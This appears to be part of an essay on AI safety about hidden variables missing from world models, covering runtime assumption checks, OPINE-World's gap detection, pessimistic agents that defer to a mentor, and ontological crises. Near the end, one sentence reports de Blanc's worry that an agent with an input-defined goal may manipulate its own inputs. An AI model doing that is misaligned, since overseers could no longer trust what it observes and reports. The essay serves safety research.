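Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that the assumptions behind a safety case often lie outside the world model. For example, engineers might approve a self-driving car for certain levels of visibility, and the car must keep checking that visibility is good enough. A monitor for the old house could similarly check the assumption that the vents are open whenever the fire is lit. This check needs a switch on the vents and no model of gases, but somebody has to know that the assumption matters.

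### Assumptions that a car can check

Seshia proposed deriving such assumptions from the system instead of from a complete description of its surroundings. *Introspective environment modelling* starts with what the system will do and what its sensors can detect. It then looks for the weakest assumption about the environment under which the system would be safe.

In Seshia's example, a self-driving car passes five slower cars, A to E, at 20 metres a second. It drives straight on and brakes if it detects something moving into its path. It needs 40 metres to stop, and Seshia allows two seconds for this. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars at most 2 metres wide, so two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are at least 1 metre apart. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance, so they can move in any way. Seshia derives the assumption that A moves sideways at less than 1 metre a second and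 B at less than 0.5, the speed at which B would cross a 1-metre gap in two seconds.

The car checks these two speeds every few milliseconds, and if either is too high, it switches to a more cautious mode. It doesn't need to predict whether the other drivers are tired, drunk or looking for a turning, because any hidden cause that makes B swerve has to act through B's sideways speed, which the car can measure.

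The two seconds are too short, though. A car braking steadily from 20 metres a second takes four seconds to stop in 40 metres, so B could cross the gap in that time at only 0.25 metres a second. This slip in a simple illustration is easy to find because Seshia states all the numbers.

A missing variable is harder to find. To deal with it, Seshia relies on the condition mentioned earlier, that the specification about what the sensors detect (Φ) must imply the true specification (Φ\*). More precisely, a system that satisfies Φ must also satisfy Φ\* in every environment consistent with Σ, the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce. Without this condition, the car could meet every requirement about what it detects and still hit something it doesn't detect.

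The condition is useful because designers only have to describe the sensors. Seshia expects this to be easier than describing the environment, since there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. The condition suits collisions particularly well, because a collision depends on distance, and a laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without recognising it. The model therefore doesn't need a separate variable for a cow on the road. But the condition no longer holds if the scanner fails to register an object, such as a cyclist.

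The heating controller fails it too. Two houses can have identical thermometer readings while only one has breathable air, so no rule about those readings implies that the residents are safe. A designer who tried to prove the implication would find the gap, but only if Φ* included a condition on the air. If Φ* required only that the house stay between 18 and 23°C, the proof would succeed.

Seshia also requires that checking an assumption take little time and memory, and that the assumption fail well before the specification does. He illustrates both requirements with an algorithm from earlier work. In his example, car A tries to keep car B in sight while car C may get in the way. The algorithm builds a graph of every way B and C could make A fail. It then finds a set of moves that separates the starting positions from all the failures, with each move at least a chosen number of steps before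 a failure. With one step of warning, it finds three combinations of moves by B and C that should make A hand control to its driver.

However, the graph contains only three cars on ten numbered squares, so the algorithm cannot find a danger involving anything else, such as a motorcycle. This is an easier problem than the one Seshia set out, because the list of variables is complete from the start. He also acknowledges that the method is hard to scale, requires dividing the road into discrete squares and uses a much simplified sensor.

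### Mixed outcomes as a clue

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, which adds variables when its predictions fail. It does this in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions. The player sees only coloured pixels and has to discover the objects, the rules and the goal by trying things out.

The system uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to build its world model in three forms. It keeps notes in ordinary language, including unconfirmed guesses, and writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action. It also keeps a *Bayesian layer*, a table of how often each action has had each effect on each type of object. The system uses this table to identify which effects it still doesn't understand.

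Suppose the system has pressed "right" ten times. The player moved six times and stayed put four times. The games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the ten situations can't all have been the same. The model has merged states that it should keep apart. The language model might then propose a new property, such as whether there is a wall to the player's right:

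| | Moved | Stayed put |
|---|---|---|
| All ten attempts | 6 | 4 |
| No wall to the right | 6 | 0 |
| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 |

To decide whether to keep a proposed property, the system calculates the entropy of the outcomes, which here is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if both outcomes are equally likely. It starts each count at one instead of zero to allow for small samples. The entropy is 0.98 before the system splits the observations by the property and averages 0.59 afterwards. One test requires a fall of at least 0.05 and at least one group with three or more observations, 95 per cent of which have the same outcome. This split passes easily. The system then checks whether the revised program reproduces all the observations so far.

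By itself, the language model scored 1.5 per cent on a measure that compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. With the full system around it, it scored 78.40 per cent and finished 20 of the 25 public games. When Courtis and colleagues removed the Bayesian layer, the score fell by 20.24 points and the system finished 12 games. In some games, the reduced system kept repeating similar moves and never tested the object it needed. In a comparison limited to 400 actions per game, random exploration scored 39 per cent, the version without the Bayesian layer scored 53 per cent, and the full system scored 66 per cent.

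These results show that a machine can sometimes notice a gap in its own ontology and fill it. About a quarter of the improvement depended on the Bayesian layer, so much of the rest presumably came from the notes, the program and the planning. The comparison used only one language model, and a system from NVIDIA scored 85.1 per cent with a stronger model.

Even in these games, mixed outcomes alone don't show what caused them. The table might lack a property such as the wall, treat two kinds of object as one, confuse two objects between frames, or overlook something that happened several moves earlier. The system can only test the explanations that it or the language model proposes.

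The games are also a favourable case. Since they are deterministic, a single exception proves that something is missing. If one box in 200 leaks in the warehouse, that might be chance, and the manager may see nothing to explain. The system can also experiment freely in a game, because a mistake wastes only some moves. The warehouse robot would have to handle about 600 boxes at speed to get three examples, each of them an acid spill. The player can also tell from the game when it has succeeded. Nothing in the heating data shows that the air has become unsafe, and closing the vents never has mixed effects on the temperature, so nothing would prompt this method to look for a new variable. Courtis and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic, discrete games, and offer no guarantee for states the system hasn't visited.

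### Asking different teams

A designer could start with models that have different variables instead of waiting for data. Worst-case planning suits this approach because it rejects a plan if even one model predicts unacceptable harm. If four teams forget arsenic and a fifth includes it, the fifth team's model is enough to reject the wells.

How much this helps depends on why teams forget things. Suppose each of five teams has a 50 per cent chance of omitting arsenic. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all five omit it is about 3 per cent. But suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody in their profession considers arsenic. If each team's overall chance of omitting it is still 50 per cent, the chance that all five do so is just over 30 per cent, and adding a sixth team makes almost no difference. Shared training can make the teams fail together, as cold weather can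 with the relief valves.

Asking a hydrologist, a toxicologist and a plumber would therefore be better than asking five hydrologists. The ozone modellers worked in separate institutions but still used the same variables.

AI systems could make it much easier to produce a variety of models. A designer could ask several language models for a hundred models of the water supply, telling one to think like a doctor and another like a saboteur. Some of the results would very probably include arsenic, a well-known danger in groundwater. There is more reason to worry about less familiar dangers, because different language models tend to share errors, and a hundred answers may represent far fewer independent attempts. No source discussed so far measures how often language models omit the same variable when they write world models, so the value of this approach is uncertain.

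A common modelling language such as ARIA's would help combine the results, but the simplest method may be to list all the teams' variables and ask each team why it left out those that others included. Learning that a team forgot a variable is valuable even if nobody runs the models.

### When another variable is worth having

A list that only grows soon becomes unusable. Damm and Finkbeiner's *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* gives a formal test for when to stop adding to it. A model's *perimeter* is the set of environment variables it describes.

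One example is a driver-assistance system that must above all stay safe and, if possible, avoid braking. In a simple model, an obstacle somewhere ahead triggers a warning. If the car then doesn't brake, it may crash, or the obstacle may turn out to be in the other lane. The designer can't say that braking on a warning is always the better policy, because never braking is sometimes just as safe and avoids an unnecessary stop.

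A refined model adds the lanes, and the warning occurs only when the obstacle is in the car's own lane. Braking on a warning then does at least as well as never braking or always braking, whatever obstacles and burst tyres occur. Damm and Finkbeiner call this *remorse-free* dominance, because the driver never has reason to regret the policy. Adding the lanes was useful because it settled which policy to choose.

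They call a model *optimal* if it already has a policy that stays dominant under every further refinement, and they prove that a computer can check whether a model is optimal. That sounds like a test for missing variables. If a model passes, the designer can safely ignore the colour of the pumps without first having to think of it.

But the test covers a refinement only if the simpler model already allows all of its behaviours. The earlier model of a cooling room, whose designer forgot about windows, doesn't allow the drop to 12°C that an open window can cause. A model with windows therefore wouldn't count as a refinement, and the test would ignore it. The test also keeps the objectives fixed. A heating model could pass with "close the vents" as its dominant policy, because closing the vents remains the best way to save energy however much chemistry one adds. So once the designer has a sound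 model, the test helps with variables that affect the stated objectives, but it doesn't find new objectives.

### Every computable model at once

The largest change of ontology would be to stop choosing one and use the set mentioned earlier, which includes every theory that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method based on such a set in the 1960s. Programs can use any variables, so some models in the set include cold weather, arsenic and things nobody has named.

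*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines such a set with worst-case planning. Its agent can use world models that predict observations and rewards from everything it has done and seen. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until they have more than a fraction β of the total probability, then plans for the worst of these. It can also ask a mentor, such as a human operator, to act in its place. It is more likely to ask when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent would, and it always asks if its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

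They prove that if β is high enough, the agent probably never causes an event for the first time by its own choice, even if nobody has described that event. The proof uses a pessimistic twin of the true model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, all data fits the twin and the true model equally well, so the twin stays in the set if β is high enough. The agent therefore expects zero reward if it causes the event.

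Suppose the heating controller has always kept the vents open. One model in its set predicts that closing them would ruin everything, and years of data with open vents can't refute that prediction, so the controller keeps them open or asks the owner. This protects the residents even though no one has mentioned carbon monoxide. Avoiding new actions in this way is one of the few methods that can prevent a hidden harm, because it doesn't require any idea of what the action would damage.

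The protection has limits:

- The agent must be able to recognise the event from its own history. If it closed the vents all summer with the fire off, and its records don't show whether the fire is lit, closing them in winter is nothing new.
- The mentor may set a bad precedent. If the company's engineers don't know about the arsenic and start pumping from the wells, the agent can continue.
- The probability of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the twin. If that prior is one in a billion, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999999.

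Cohen and Hutter respond to the last problem by letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model becomes much more probable before the agent takes over. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become rare. The agent can do better if, for example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, because the agent learns to favour the more rewarding one. But they don't show how long this takes, and nobody can carry out the calculations for a set this large. Somebody would have to choose a smaller set for a practical version.

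A universal set is also limited because each model in it only predicts observations and rewards. A program that calculates arsenic levels internally and one that doesn't are the same model if they make the same predictions. The set can therefore represent any computable hidden cause, but only through its effects on the data. It can't lead the agent to avoid a harm that never affects the agent's observations or reward, except by making the agent avoid anything new.

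### Writing the specification again

Even if one of these methods succeeds and the new model of the house includes carbon monoxide, the safety specification still mentions only temperature. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the general problem an *ontological crisis*, which occurs when an agent with a goal written in the terms of one model adopts another model in which those terms may not exist. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal is no longer clearly defined.

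His solution is to translate each new state x into the old terms with a map φ and apply the old goal U to the result, so the new goal is U(φ(x)). He looks for the φ that lets each model imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible.

De Blanc tests this method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. A search program matches the two ends correctly and splits the middle square of the five about equally between the two middle squares of the four. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems the sensible result. He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

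This preserves the old goal, but for a hidden harm the old goal is the problem. In the house, the natural translation ignores the new variable:

| New state | Translation | Old specification |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C, 5 parts per million of carbon monoxide | 19°C | acceptable |
| 19°C, 800 parts per million | 19°C | acceptable |
| 15°C, 5 parts per million | 15°C | unacceptable |

The first two states have the same translation, so U must give them the same value. A better translation wouldn't help, because nothing in the old model corresponds to poisoned air. Someone has to add a new clause to the specification. A system that discovers a gas by itself still lacks the rule that people mustn't breathe it.

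De Blanc mentions that the crisis can also be avoided by defining the goal entirely by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Cohen and Hutter's agent does this. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may try to manipulate those inputs.

A set of models with several ontologies requires this work for every model. If one team models water levels and another models illnesses, the clause "at most a 5 per cent chance of a shortage" has no meaning in the second team's model. The verifier could skip any clause that a model can't express, but then a clause might go unchecked in every model. It could instead reject the plan, but then almost every plan would fail. Requiring at least one model to cover each clause might work. This would catch clauses that nobody had modelled,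 but it would miss harms that no clause describes.

It is also hard to say whether a 4 per cent risk of shortage in one model is worse than a 1 per cent risk of illness in another. The designer can set a separate limit for each risk, or ask every team to predict a common event such as "serious harm". In the second case, the teams have to agree on what counts as serious harm, and each has to express that definition in its own model's variables.

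### The price of a wider set

A plan's worst-case score is the minimum across the models, so adding a model can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The planner therefore rejects at least as many plans as before. Suppose each model wrongly rejects a safe plan 2 per cent of the time, and these errors are independent. With five models, the planner rejects about 10 per cent of safe plans, and with fifty it rejects about 64 per cent. Errors will be more independent among teams chosen for their differences, so the variety that helps to find missing variables also makes false rejections more common.

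Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment by Gaskett, who found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their β lets the designer choose how pessimistic to be, but lowering it drops the least probable models first. A model with an unusual variable that no data yet support is likely to be among them.

A designer can reduce this drawback by investigating a rejection before acting on it. If 49 models approve the wells and one predicts illness, the company can send a water sample to a laboratory, which costs much less than giving up the wells. The unusual model is useful even if its forecast is poor, because the company learns from it what to test for. Investigating takes time and needs someone who can judge the result, so it suits a choice of water supply better than a controller that acts every few milliseconds.
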